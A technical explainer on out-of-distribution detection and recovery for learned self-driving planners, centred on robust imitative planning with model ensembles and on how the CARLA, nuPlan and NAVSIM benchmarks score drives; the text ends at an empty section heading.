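# Out-of-distribution detection and recovery for learned driving planners

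## Learned planners and what counts as an unfamiliar scene

The planner is the software that decides where a self-driving car should go next. Several times a second, it outputs a plan, or trajectory, which gives the path the car should follow for the next few seconds and the time at which it should reach each point. Engineers can write a planner as a set of rules, or they can train a model on recordings of driving to produce the plan. A planner trained this way is called a learned planner.

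A learned planner can drive well on roads like those in its training data and then, in a scene unlike them, output a dangerous plan with no outward sign of trouble. Research on the problem has two halves. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to recognise, during the drive, an OOD scene, meaning one that is absent from the distribution that produced the training data or very improbable under it. Recovery means completing the drive safely despite the difference. The best-known method that attempts both is robust imitative planning, which scores each candidate plan with several models. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*

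Recovery looks harder than detection. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, point out that a robot must still choose an action after a monitor has flagged its model as unreliable, and they consider designing a safe response a much larger problem than measuring one model's uncertainty. Their paper is a position paper without experiments. Whether driving results support this view depends a good deal on how one defines an unfamiliar scene, a correct alarm and a successful drive.

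### What goes in, what comes out, and how imitation trains it

In the set-up of Filos and colleagues, the planner receives an observation *x* of the scene from the car's sensors and a goal from a navigation system. It outputs a plan *y* = (s₁, …, s_T), a list of positions at successive moments. A separate controller works out the steering, braking and throttle needed to move the car from each position to the next. Other planners instead receive a map and a list of the surrounding vehicles and pedestrians with their positions and speeds. Planners that go straight from camera images to a plan are called "end-to-end".

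Imitation learning trains the model on pairs of a scene and the plan that an expert driver carried out there. The model assigns a probability density q(y | x; θ) to every possible plan, where θ stands for its adjustable parameters, often millions of them. Training looks for the parameters under which the experts' plans are most probable:

θ* = the θ that maximises the average of log q(y | x; θ) over the recorded pairs (x, y)

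Filos and colleagues compute the density of a plan as a product of terms, one for each time step. Each term is the density of the next position under a normal distribution whose centre and spread depend on the scene and the positions so far. Because later steps depend on earlier ones, the model can assign high density to passing an obstacle on the left and to passing it on the right without also assigning high density to the path through the middle.

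The average in that formula covers only recorded pairs, so if no recording contains a roundabout, no term depends on what the model outputs at one. Many settings of θ fit the recordings about equally well but give different plans at a roundabout, and which setting training reaches can depend on chance factors such as the random starting values. The model still returns a probability distribution over plans there, as it does for any scene, and that distribution can be sharply peaked on a bad plan. Filos and colleagues illustrate this with a schematic case in which two of three models in an unfamiliar scene give their highest scores to different plans that both end in catastrophe.

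A learned planner can still work outside its training data. Staying between the lane markings is right on nearly every road, and a model that has learned to do this will carry the habit to new roads. But a model may equally have learned to rely on something that merely accompanied the right action. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that identifies a pan partly by the kitchen behind it and then fails when the pan lies on a sofa. If every pan in the training data is in a kitchen, a model that relies on the background gets the same training score as one that recognizes the pan itself.

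### Two ways to leave the training data

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a planner's training data and those it encounters in use. The cause can be a new scene. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) lists unfamiliar road geometry, different traffic density, changed driving norms and new regulations. The cause can also be in the car itself. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) mentions a blurred camera, a sensor mounting that has worn loose, and a software module that reads a Fahrenheit temperature as Celsius.

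Many unfamiliar scenes result from covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right response to any given input does not. The standard example is driving at night after training by day. Left-hand traffic is harder for a planner trained on right-hand traffic, because the right plan for much the same view of a junction also changes.

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) trained a planner called UrbanDriver only on recordings from Las Vegas and tested it in simulated traffic in four cities. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.57 in Las Vegas, 0.50 in Boston, 0.32 in Pittsburgh and 0.18 in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. Even within the United States, its score fell by about an eighth in Boston and nearly half in Pittsburgh, so whether a city is new is a poor measure of how far a scene lies from the training data.

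A planner can also encounter unfamiliar situations on a street that appears in its training data a thousand times. Expert drivers stay near the middle of their lane, so the recordings hold few examples of a car half a metre off centre and pointing slightly the wrong way. A small planning error puts the vehicle in such a position, where the next plan is a little less reliable, and the errors build up. This gradual departure from the positions and speeds of expert driving is called drift, and the planner's own output causes it. Sinha and colleagues describe the same effect in a delivery drone. Its makers collect data with a slow, cautious policy, but the drone then flies aggressively, and its learned model of how others react to it becomes dangerously inaccurate. Sinha and colleagues also see an opportunity, since a robot that can cause this shift can also choose actions that avoid it.

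Karnchanachari and colleagues also provide evidence on drift. They compared UrbanDriver, this time trained on all four cities, with a hand-written rule, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which follows the centre of the lane and sets the speed by the gap to the vehicle ahead. When the task was only to match the human driver's plan from recorded positions, UrbanDriver scored 0.90 and the rule 0.30. When the car actually moved according to the plans, the rule scored higher, 0.73 to 0.68. They attribute this reversal to the simulated drive developing into situations that were never in the training data. In a further test, where the other cars reacted to the planner, the rule led by 0.76 to 0.67, but it may have had an unfair advantage because the simulated cars obeyed a similar rule. That problem does not affect the 0.73 to 0.68 result, because the surrounding traffic in that test repeated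 its recorded movements.

### Novel, uncertain, wrong

The novelty of a scene, the uncertainty of a planner and the failure of a plan are separate properties, and one does not imply the next. Novelty is a relation between a scene and a set of training data, so it is the same for every planner trained on that set. Uncertainty belongs to a particular planner. Failure depends on what would happen on the road if the car carried out the plan.

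Novelty is a matter of degree. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of photographs in steps and gave them to an image classifier. Its accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and then 38%. Anyone labeling these photographs as OOD has to choose where in the series to start.

An image can also fall outside the system's intended operating conditions, its training data, or what the model has learned. Hodge and colleagues explain this with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside its operational design domain, the conditions its makers intended it for. A rare European sign lies inside that domain but appears in only a few training images. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that does appear in the training images, because of how its makers set up the training. A measure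 of distance from the training data may well detect the Chinese sign and the rare one, but it won't detect the badly learned sign, which is not far from that data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), who work on runway detection for landing aircraft, therefore propose different monitors for these cases in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, including one that checks the model's internal state and output for signs of an error.

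Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, and more data could reduce it. Only this kind of uncertainty is closely related to novelty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even with more data. For example, a car waiting at a junction without its indicator on may turn left or right, and more recordings of such junctions will not settle which.

Engineers usually estimate epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble, which is several models trained separately on the same task. The models learn similar answers where training data are plentiful, but they disagree where data are missing because their answers there depend more on their different random starting weights. Disagreement is therefore a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Agreement is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the models share their training data and usually their architecture. Five planners trained on right-hand traffic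 could all confidently choose the right-hand lane in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left.

Guérin and colleagues measured how many of an image classifier's errors a perfect novelty detector would catch, using 27 test sets and two network designs. They had built the test sets themselves and knew which images were novel, so they could simulate a monitor that rejected every novel image and accepted every familiar one. When the novel images showed entirely new kinds of object, which the classifier was bound to get wrong, the monitor still typically missed more than 7% of all errors, because the classifier also got some familiar images wrong. When the novel images were brightened, blurred or deliberately manipulated, the monitor missed more errors and also rejected many images that the classifier had got right. One of the networks misclassified 127 even of the 50,000 images it was trained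 on.

These results came from small pictures of cats and trucks, so the figures do not carry over to driving. The argument probably applies even more strongly to driving, because a scene usually allows many acceptable plans, whereas a classifier's answer is either right or wrong. Most odd-looking details of a street make no difference to any of those plans.

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) counts a new set of environments as OOD only if the robot's expected cost is higher there than in the training environments. The cost might record how close a drone comes to an obstacle. If the drone's policy is insensitive to colour and lighting, repainting the walls should raise no alarm, but packing the obstacles closer together should. During training, the method computes an upper limit on the expected cost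 that holds with a chosen probability. In use, it raises an alarm when costs exceed that limit by more than chance would explain. This provides statistical guarantees, but the robot must first incur the costs over a handful of trials. That is acceptable for a drone in a test hall but a problem for a car at a single unfamiliar junction.

*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) adapts this approach to driving. In its example, the software expects a neighbouring car to stay in its lane. The prediction is wrong if the car turns either way, but dangerous only if it turns into the self-driving vehicle's path. The detector samples predicted futures, computes the planner's cost in each, and raises an alarm if the cost that actually follows ranks among the highest in the sample. It runs in less than a tenth of a millisecond,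 but it too responds to events that have already begun. Sinha and colleagues also separate errors that matter from those that don't. In their example, a drone's failure to recognise a distant bird of an unknown breed hardly matters, but its failure to recognise a nearby tree does.

The everyday cases below are illustrations, not measurements. The last column supposes a novelty detector that makes no mistakes.

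| Situation | Scene novel? | Epistemic uncertainty | Does the plan fail? | Effect of a flawless novelty alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady traffic on a road well covered by the data | No | Low | No | No alarm, and none needed |
| Carnival floats parked behind a barrier beside the road | Yes | Perhaps high | No | Interrupts a safe drive |
| A car at a junction may turn either way; the planner waits | No | Low (the uncertainty is irreducible) | No | No alarm, and none needed |
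| A child runs out from behind a van on an ordinary street | No | Low | Yes | No alarm before the crash |
| Left-hand traffic after right-hand training; all models in the ensemble pick the wrong lane | Yes | Low | Yes | Catches an error that the ensemble misses |
| First roundabout; the models disagree and the chosen plan cuts the island | Yes | High | Yes | Justified alarm |
| Familiar street, but the car has drifted towards the kerb | The street no, the position yes | Varies | Perhaps | Works only if "scene" includes the car's own position |

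A study therefore has to decide what its detector should detect. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong outputs and accepts right ones, whether or not the input is novel. Filos and colleagues write of detecting OOD events, but they measured detection by how well the model's uncertainty correlated with driving infractions, so their test is closer to detecting failure than detecting novelty. Results for failure detection and novelty detection often appear under the same label.

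### From a score to an alarm

A novelty score is a number, computed while driving, that is meant to be higher in unfamiliar scenes. An alarm occurs when the score rises above a chosen threshold. An alarm in an OOD scene is a true alarm, one in a familiar scene is a false alarm, and an OOD scene without an alarm is a miss.

In a set of seven scenes, four are familiar and score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and three are OOD and score 4, 5 and 7. A threshold of 3.5 flags all three OOD scenes but also one of the familiar ones. A threshold of 6.5 gives no false alarms but misses two of the three OOD scenes. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the rate of true alarms against the rate of false alarms as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD scene scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one,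 which is 50% by chance. In this example, the OOD scenes with scores of 4 and 5 each outscore three familiar scenes, and the one with a score of 7 outscores all four. The OOD scene therefore scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, for an AUROC of 83%.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful in a car, because AUROC doesn't account for how rare OOD scenes are. Suppose 10 scenes in 10,000 are OOD, and a threshold catches 9 of them but also triggers false alarms in 5% of the familiar scenes. The detector's AUROC could easily be above 90%, but it would raise about 500 false alarms along with the 9 correct ones.

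How much false alarms matter depends on the fallback, the prepared safer action or planner that takes over after an alarm or a failed check. Slowing down a little 500 times is a nuisance, but 500 emergency stops in traffic would be dangerous. Guarantees do not remove the trade-off between false alarms and misses. The 2022 detector of Farid and colleagues has proven upper limits on both rates, but the two limits always add up to one, so a lower limit on one rate means a higher limit on the other. They attribute this to their proof and report that both rates were low in their experiments.

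### How CARLA and nuPlan score a drive

Most of the evidence comes from two simulators, and they suit different kinds of novelty.

CARLA is a simulator that renders towns, weather and traffic with computer graphics. A planner in CARLA usually works from simulated sensors. The rules of CARLA's public ranking, *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, allow up to four cameras, two radars and one LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances). Researchers can turn day into night, or send the same planner down the same street with and without rain. However, Karnchanachari and colleagues criticise graphical simulators for lacking real maps and realistic behaviour by other road users, so a planner's failure in CARLA's fog is only indirect evidence about real fog.

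The main measure is the driving score, which the ranking computes for each route:

driving score = percentage of the route completed × infraction penalty

The penalty is a factor that shrinks with collisions and traffic violations. In earlier versions it shrank exponentially, so a planner could sometimes score higher by stopping early than by finishing the route. If each infraction halved the factor, for example, a car that stopped for good halfway without an infraction would score 50, while one that finished the route with two infractions would score 25. CARLA's maintainers found that teams were looking for the best moment to stop, and they replaced the exponential penalty with a linear one to remove this incentive. Older driving scores may therefore overstate the performance of planners that stop early.

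Bench2Drive, a newer benchmark within CARLA, uses 220 routes that cover 44 kinds of interaction with other traffic (*SparseDriveV2*, 2026). It reports a success rate as well as the driving score. According to *DriveDPO* (2025), a drive counts as a success only if the vehicle reaches its destination within the time limit and commits no violation, so progress cannot compensate for a safety violation.

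nuPlan, which Karnchanachari and colleagues built, starts from real traffic: 1,282 hours of manual driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, sorted into 73 types of scenario. The planner usually receives the map and the surrounding road users as ready-made objects, with positions and speeds that software worked out afterwards from the recordings. The dataset leaves out heavy rain and night driving, since they would have spoiled that processing. An unusual-looking vehicle reaches such a planner as a box with a speed, much like any other vehicle. What can be novel in nuPlan is the shape of the road and the behaviour of the traffic; for novelty of appearance one has to go to CARLA or to sensor-based tests.

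In its interactive tests nuPlan scores each scenario as a product. The first factors are penalties, which can be 0 and so wipe out the whole score: for a collision that was the planner's fault, for leaving the drivable area, for driving against the traffic and for making no progress. They multiply a weighted average of four further measures:

- time to collision, whether the car keeps enough seconds between itself and an impact (weight 5)
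- progress along the route (weight 5)
- respect for the speed limit (weight 4)
- comfort (weight 2)

A planner whose only fault is keeping too short a distance scores 11/16, or 0.69. If it also causes a collision with another vehicle, it scores 0.

### Open loop, closed loop and the four-second test

The same planner can look excellent or poor depending on whether the test carries out its plans. In an open-loop test, the planner receives a recorded scene and outputs a plan, which the evaluator compares with what the human driver did. The next scene comes from the recording regardless of the plan, so drift cannot occur. *NAVSIM* (2024) notes that a planner given only the car's own motion, with no view of the road, reached record open-loop scores on the popular nuScenes dataset, where about three quarters of the scenarios are straight driving.

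In a closed-loop test, the planner's actions change its next inputs. CARLA's route tests work this way, and so do two of nuPlan's three challenges. In nuPlan's non-reactive challenge, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does. In the reactive challenge, other vehicles use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) to brake for the car in front, while pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording. A standard nuPlan run lasts 15 seconds, and the planner makes a new plan every tenth of a second.

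NAVSIM, the benchmark that the 2024 paper introduced, lies in between. It uses real camera and LiDAR recordings from the nuPlan cars. The planner receives one scene and outputs one four-second plan, after which nobody consults it again. A simulator drives the car along the plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, and the evaluator computes the PDM score (named after a rule-based planner, the Predictive Driver Model):

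PDM score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC is 0 for an at-fault collision with a road user, ½ for one with a static object and otherwise 1. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. EP is progress as a share of what a rule-based planner with complete information could safely achieve. TTC is time to collision, and C is comfort. Suppose a plan stays on the road, hits nothing, is comfortable and makes 80% of the possible progress, but comes too close to the car in front. It scores (4 + 0 + 2)/12 = 0.5.

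The PDM score tracks closed-loop results better than distance from the human's path does, as the NAVSIM paper found with some 150 planners on nuPlan. But it still tests only single plans. The paper warns that a high PDM score need not mean a high closed-loop score, and recommends CARLA as a complement. *BLUE* (2026) reports results on both NAVSIM and three CARLA benchmarks.

The warning matters more now that scores have risen. In 2024 the best of the established planners in the paper scored 84.0 out of 100, against 94.8 for the human drivers. By January 2026 *Driving on Registers* (2026) reported 94.6. That score does not show human-level driving, even over four seconds. The new planner scored higher than the human drivers on progress (91.6 against 87.5) but lower on avoiding collisions (99.1 against 100), and under the scoring formula its gain on progress offset most of its loss on collisions.

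NAVSIM's second version adds a test of drift, described in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025). Each scene comes with pre-made views of what the cameras would have recorded if the car had ended up elsewhere after four seconds. These alternative positions are up to two metres to either side, in half-metre steps, and at various distances along the road. The evaluator scores the planner's plan in the original scene, then scores new plans from the alternative positions, giving most weight to the positions nearest the first plan's endpoint, and multiplies the two results. The weight of a position at distance *d* from that endpoint is proportional to exp(−d² / 2σ²), and *CodeWAM* (2026) reports that the released software sets σ² to 0.1 square metres. A position half a metre away therefore counts 29% as much as one at the endpoint, and a position a metre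 away counts less than 1% as much.

Across 83 planners, this two-stage score correlated at 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. The gain is modest and applies to mild drift. Cao and colleagues discarded starting positions from which the car would already be breaking a rule, as well as motion histories that differed from the human driver's by more than 20 degrees in heading. The prepared views also show already recorded streets from new positions, and they add no new kinds of road or road user.

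## Robust imitative planning: scoring each plan with several models

Robust imitative planning (RIP) trains several models to score how closely a plan resembles expert driving. It combines the scores to choose the car's plan and uses the spread between them as the novelty score. Tigas, Filos and colleagues presented a first version in *Robust Imitative Planning* at a 2019 workshop. They started from a problem that Sinha and colleagues later stressed, which is that knowing a model is unsure does not tell the car what to do instead. Filos and colleagues published the full method in 2020, and *Forecasting the Past* (2026) still uses two versions of it as baselines for detecting distribution shift.

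### Planning with one model

RIP builds on the deep imitative model. *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control* (Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine, 2018) introduced this model to combine imitation learning with conventional planning. Imitation learning produces expert-like driving but is hard to direct towards new goals. Conventional planning can aim for any goal, but it requires a reward function that captures good driving, which is difficult to write.

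The deep imitative model keeps the two jobs apart. Training ignores goals and produces only the density q(y | x) over expert plans. The goal G comes in when the car is driving:

chosen plan = the y that maximises log q(y | x) + log p(G | y)

The first term, the imitation prior, is high for plans that an expert might have carried out in this scene. The second, the goal likelihood, is high for plans that lead to the goal. A simple version uses a normal distribution around the goal, whose logarithm is −d²/2ε² plus a constant, where d is the distance from the plan's last position to the goal and ε is a tolerance that the engineers choose. They can add other penalties in the same way. Rhinehart and colleagues added one for simulated potholes marked on the map. The training data contained no potholes. Over ten drives in the training town, the car hit 10 of 230 potholes with the penalty, compared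 with 177 without it, though one of the ten drives now failed.

A plan in this system has 40 positions, one for every tenth of a second over four seconds. The network receives a laser scan, the car's recent positions and the state of the traffic light. For each step it takes the position the car would reach at constant velocity, then adds a correction m and a spread σ:

sₜ = 2sₜ₋₁ − sₜ₋₂ + mₜ + σₜzₜ

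Here zₜ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. In a given scene, the draws z₁, …, z₄₀ determine the whole plan, so the software can search over z instead of positions. It does this by gradient ascent, starting from random values of z, computing the resulting plan and its score, taking a small step in the direction that raises the score fastest, and repeating. The search can stop at a plan that scores higher than similar plans but isn't the best overall, so the starting values matter. The controller then follows the plan for a short stretch before the software computes a new one.

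In about 8,000 rounds of planning in CARLA, the imitation prior of the chosen plan averaged about 104 and the goal term −4. The prior is a log-density, which can be positive because a density can exceed 1 when the distribution is concentrated within a small fraction of a metre. Only the differences between plans' scores affect which plan is chosen.

Rhinehart and colleagues also tested a single model's score as a reliability check. They set the threshold one standard deviation below the average score on validation data and tried it on 1,650 held-out scenes. The check rejected 97.5% of plans towards goals 2.5 metres off the road. It also rejected about a tenth of plans towards places where the expert had gone, and about a quarter of those towards ordinary points on the route 20 metres ahead. The test varied the goal but not the kind of scene. When a model encounters its first roundabout, its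 learned density may be wrong, in which case a high score from that model alone is poor evidence that the plan is good.

### Adding the ensemble

RIP trains K such models, each from different starting parameters and on its own bootstrap sample, a set of recordings drawn at random with replacement from the full data. Some recordings appear several times in a sample, and about 37% do not appear at all. Filos and colleagues treat the models as a rough sample from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution over parameter settings that remain plausible given the data.

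Every model scores every candidate plan. The novelty score of a plan is the variance of its log-likelihood across the models:

u(y) = variance over k of log q(y | x; θₖ)

To choose a plan, RIP combines the K scores into one number and adds the goal term:

chosen plan = the y that maximises combine[log q(y | x; θ₁), …, log q(y | x; θ_K)] + log p(G | y)

The goal term is the same for every model, so it has no effect on the variance. Filos and colleagues compare three rules for combining the scores:

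- best case: take the highest score
- average: take the mean
- worst case: take the lowest score

The best case serves only as a baseline. The worst case comes from robust control, a branch of engineering that optimises for the least favourable model still consistent with the data. The average comes from Bayesian decision theory, with a plan's log-likelihood as its value.

### A worked example

Suppose a car reaches its first roundabout and has three candidate plans. Plan A cuts across the island, plan B enters against the traffic, and plan C goes round slowly in the correct direction. All three end equally close to the goal, so the goal term does not affect which plan is chosen. The numbers in this example are invented.

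| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Best case | Average | Worst case | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −9 | −10 | −1 | −6.67 | −10 | 16.2 |
| B | −10 | −1 | −9 | −1 | −6.67 | −10 | 16.2 |
| C | −4 | −4 | −5 | −4 | −4.33 | −5 | 0.22 |

With a single deep imitative model, the chosen plan depends on which model the engineers happened to train. Model 1 scores plan A highest, model 2 plan B, and model 3 plan C. Under the best-case rule, the two dangerous plans, A and B, tie. The average and worst-case rules both select C.

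For plan A, the scores differ from their mean of −6.67 by 5.67, −2.33 and −3.33. The squares of these differences, 32.1, 5.4 and 11.1, average 16.2. Because the scores are natural logarithms, the gap between −1 and −10 means that model 1 gives plan A a density about 8,100 times as high as model 3 does.

The average and worst-case rules can also select different plans. A fourth plan with scores of −1, −1 and −9 would beat C on average, at −3.67, but the worst-case rule would still select C because the fourth plan's lowest score is −9. Which choice is better depends on whether model 3 has learned something that the other two have not, which nobody can know in advance.

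RIP's average is more cautious than the usual Bayesian model average, which is the mean of the models' densities. In the example, the logarithm of that mean is −2.1 for A and B and −4.2 for C, so the planner would choose a dangerous plan. RIP instead averages the logarithms, which amounts to taking a geometric mean of the densities, so one very low density sharply lowers a plan's score. Tigas and colleagues label the usual Bayesian average "soft optimistic" and class it with the baselines.

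The goal term can reduce this caution. If plan C ended three metres short of the goal while A and B reached it, a tolerance of one metre would lower C's score by 4.5 points. Its average would drop to −8.83, and the average rule would select A or B. The worst-case rule would still select C, but only narrowly, with a score of −9.5 against −10.

### Assumptions, cost and alternatives

Filos and colleagues assume they have recordings of expert driving, a controller that can follow the plan, a navigation system that supplies the goals, and accurate positions for the car and the goal.

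They call these assumptions benign and add that such components are usually easier to learn than expert driving itself. That is reasonable in ordinary conditions, but an unfamiliar situation can break the last three as well. On ice the car may not follow its plan, and among tall buildings its position estimate may be off by metres. RIP's variance measures disagreement about expert driving, so it may not rise in either case. Rhinehart and colleagues tested bad goals by placing every goal on the wrong side of the road and loosening the tolerance. The single model still completed all ten drives in the training town and seven of ten in a new one, and it seldom entered the wrong lane.

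An ensemble requires engineers to train and store K networks and run all of them at every step of the search. The example code in *OATomobile*, the 2020 paper's software library, loads four models and uses the worst-case rule. *Mimir* (2025), which proposes a different kind of planner, objects that using several models significantly increases the cost of deployment.

Gradient search is slow even with one model. Tigas and colleagues considered it too slow for real vehicles and replaced it with a library of 128 typical plans, made by clustering the experts' plans. The planner scores all 128 and picks the best, which is 400 times faster. In the 2020 version, a library of 64 plans was only 20 times faster. It did as well as gradient search in familiar scenes, but Filos and colleagues found it not useful in the unfamiliar scenes RIP was designed for, and used gradient search for their driving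 tests. A likely reason is that a library built from the training town contains no plan shaped like a roundabout.

Filos and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off a random part of a single network each time the network scores a plan. The variation between the scores replaces disagreement between models. Using one network reduces training and memory, but it must still score each plan several times.

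The paper mentions two other possible rules for combining the scores. Conditional value at risk averages the worst few scores instead of taking the single lowest. This helps when one model gives every plan a very low score. If a fourth model scored every plan at about −50, the worst-case rule would follow the small differences between that model's scores and ignore the other three models. Mean-variance optimisation takes the average score and subtracts a multiple of the variance, so disagreement between the models lowers a plan's score.

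### When all the models share a blind spot

None of these rules helps if every model makes the same mistake. Suppose the three models score a wrong plan −1, −1 and −2 and the right plan −10, −9 and −10. Every rule selects the wrong plan, and its variance is 0.22, as low as plan C's. Bootstrap samples offer little protection, because a situation that is missing from the recordings is missing from every sample drawn from them.

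*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) measures such blind spots by comparing the models in pairs and counting how often both give the same wrong answer. Five models form ten pairs, so three test images allow 30 comparisons. If 12 of those are shared errors, the "average wrong agreement" is 0.4. Using this measure for driving would first require deciding when two plans count as the same and when a plan counts as wrong.

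A driving test in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) probably shows a shared blind spot. The researchers studied cars that stop, for example at a traffic light, and then never move again. They attribute this to imitation learners picking up spurious correlations instead of the real causes of an expert's actions. In recordings, a stationary car usually stays still for the next moment, and a model can predict this well without looking at the traffic ahead. Every member of an ensemble can learn the same shortcut.

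Samsami and colleagues ran 100 navigation tasks in each of two CARLA towns. In the training town, a single deep imitative model got stuck in 40% of the tasks and RIP in 42%. In the new town, the figures were 30% and 43%. When collisions are also counted, the single model failed in 65% of tasks in the training town and 74% in the new town, compared with 77% and 83% for RIP. With 100 tasks per town, these differences could partly be due to chance. But an ensemble that corrected the shortcut should have got stuck clearly less often than the single model, and RIP did not. The study measured failures but not the variance, so it doesn't show whether the variance would have triggered an alarm.

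Objects hidden from the sensors cause a related problem. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) uses an ensemble to predict what a car will observe next, and points out that a vehicle hidden behind another may produce no disagreement among its models if everything in view is easy to predict.

Research outside driving suggests that disagreement can be a weak signal even when the models do not share an error. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five image classifiers on 200 kinds of object and tested them on nine collections of novel images. Disagreement among the five detected the novel images with an average AUROC of 83.5%. The entropy of a single classifier's output, which measures how evenly it spreads its probabilities over the possible answers, did better at 86.0%. The best result, 90.2%, came from averaging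 another novelty score across the five classifiers, which does not measure their disagreement.

They explain this by noting that unsure classifiers each spread their probability over many answers, so the five outputs look alike and disagreement stays low. RIP's variance could shrink for a similar reason. A position might lie at the centre of one model's normal distribution and one metre from the centre of another's. If both distributions have a standard deviation of 0.25 metres, the two log-densities at that position differ by 8. If both standard deviations grow to one metre, the log-densities differ by only 0.5, although the centres are still one metre apart.

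Disagreement was, however, the best signal on one set of images, which other researchers had selected because a classifier was confidently wrong about them. This favours RIP because confident errors are also the main danger in a learned planner, so the poor average result may understate how useful disagreement is for driving.

Larger networks may disagree less. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained networks of increasing width on handwritten digits. As the networks grew, disagreement fell on both familiar and novel images, while accuracy stayed about the same and AUROC rose slightly. Kirsch suspects that a wide network already averages over many smaller ones inside it, but allows for other explanations. For RIP, a threshold set for small models could therefore be far too high for larger ones.

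The type of network matters too. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) trained five networks that pass information between neighbouring points, such as sensors along a road network, to estimate traffic speeds. They compared the ensemble with a trivial method that predicts the same average and spread everywhere. On a measure that penalises unjustified confidence (lower is better), the ensemble scored 2.39 and the trivial method 1.37. The five networks had converged on nearly the same predictions, so their disagreement stayed low even far from the training data. The result does not apply directly to RIP, whose networks process a laser scan as a grid, but it is a reason for caution with planners that represent the map as a graph of lanes.

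Low disagreement is also hard to interpret. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) sets its threshold at a high quantile of the disagreement on expert data, and for one family of learners the disagreement often stayed below it. The variance alone cannot show whether those learners stayed close to expert behaviour or departed from it without pushing the ensemble's disagreement above the threshold.

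### When the chosen plan is the one the models agree on

RIP can fail to raise an alarm even when its models disagree strongly about the scene. AdaRIP, the variant that asks an expert for help after an alarm, computes the variance of the models' scores only for the plan already chosen. In the roundabout example, with an alarm threshold of 5, the more cautious worst-case rule selects plan C, whose variance is 0.22, and raises no alarm. With the same models, the best-case rule would select A or B, with a variance of 16.2, and raise one.

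If plan C is safe, an alarm would interrupt a good manoeuvre. But C may only be a plan that all three models give a similar, mediocre score. In a familiar scene, the best plan might get −1 from every model. C averages −4.33, a density 28 times lower, and the variance does not reflect that drop. A second threshold on the score itself might catch it, but in their crash tests Filos and colleagues could not detect coming crashes from a single model's score, whereas RIP's variance gave useful warning.

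The worst-case rule does not always select a plan with low variance. A plan with scores of −1, −4.9 and −4.9 has a variance of 3.4, but it would narrowly beat C because its lowest score is higher. The problem is worse with mean-variance optimisation, which subtracts the novelty score from the objective and so steers the search towards plans that will not set off the alarm.

One remedy would be to compute the variance for the plan each model rates best and average the results. In the example this gives 10.9, well above the threshold of 5. But the alarm would then also sound when the planner had already found a safe plan.

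## How robust imitative planning performed in unfamiliar CARLA scenes

In 2020 Filos and colleagues trained RIP in one CARLA town and tested it in four kinds of scene absent from the training recordings. RIP completed more drives than a single deep imitative model in all four, but it still failed more than half of its roundabout drives. Its variance gave useful warning of crashes, although the test did not measure false alarms.

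### Near-perfect scores in a second town

At the time, researchers usually trained a planner in CARLA's Town 1 and tested it in Town 2, and scores on this test had become very high. In traffic, the deep imitative model of Rhinehart and colleagues completed 84 to 100% of its drives in Town 2, depending on how they specified the goal. *Learning by Cheating* (2019) first trained a planner that receives the exact layout of the road and traffic from the simulator, then trained a camera-based planner to imitate it. The camera-based planner completed 98 to 100% of its drives in Town 2.

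The second town is fairly similar to the first. Both have three-way junctions and neither has a roundabout, according to *Dynamic Conditional Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022).

The scoring was also lenient. In the original benchmark, introduced with the simulator in *CARLA* (2017), a drive succeeds if the car reaches its destination in time, even if it has a collision or runs red lights. Rhinehart and colleagues counted collisions as failures, but not red lights, and one version of their planner had a red-light violation rate of 54% in Town 2. *Learning by Cheating* also reports results on a stricter benchmark, where a collision above a set severity fails the drive. On that benchmark, in CARLA 0.9.6 and in weather new to the planner, the paper's planner had a success rate in Town 2 of 70% on empty streets and 39% in dense traffic.

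### The CARNOVEL routes and scores

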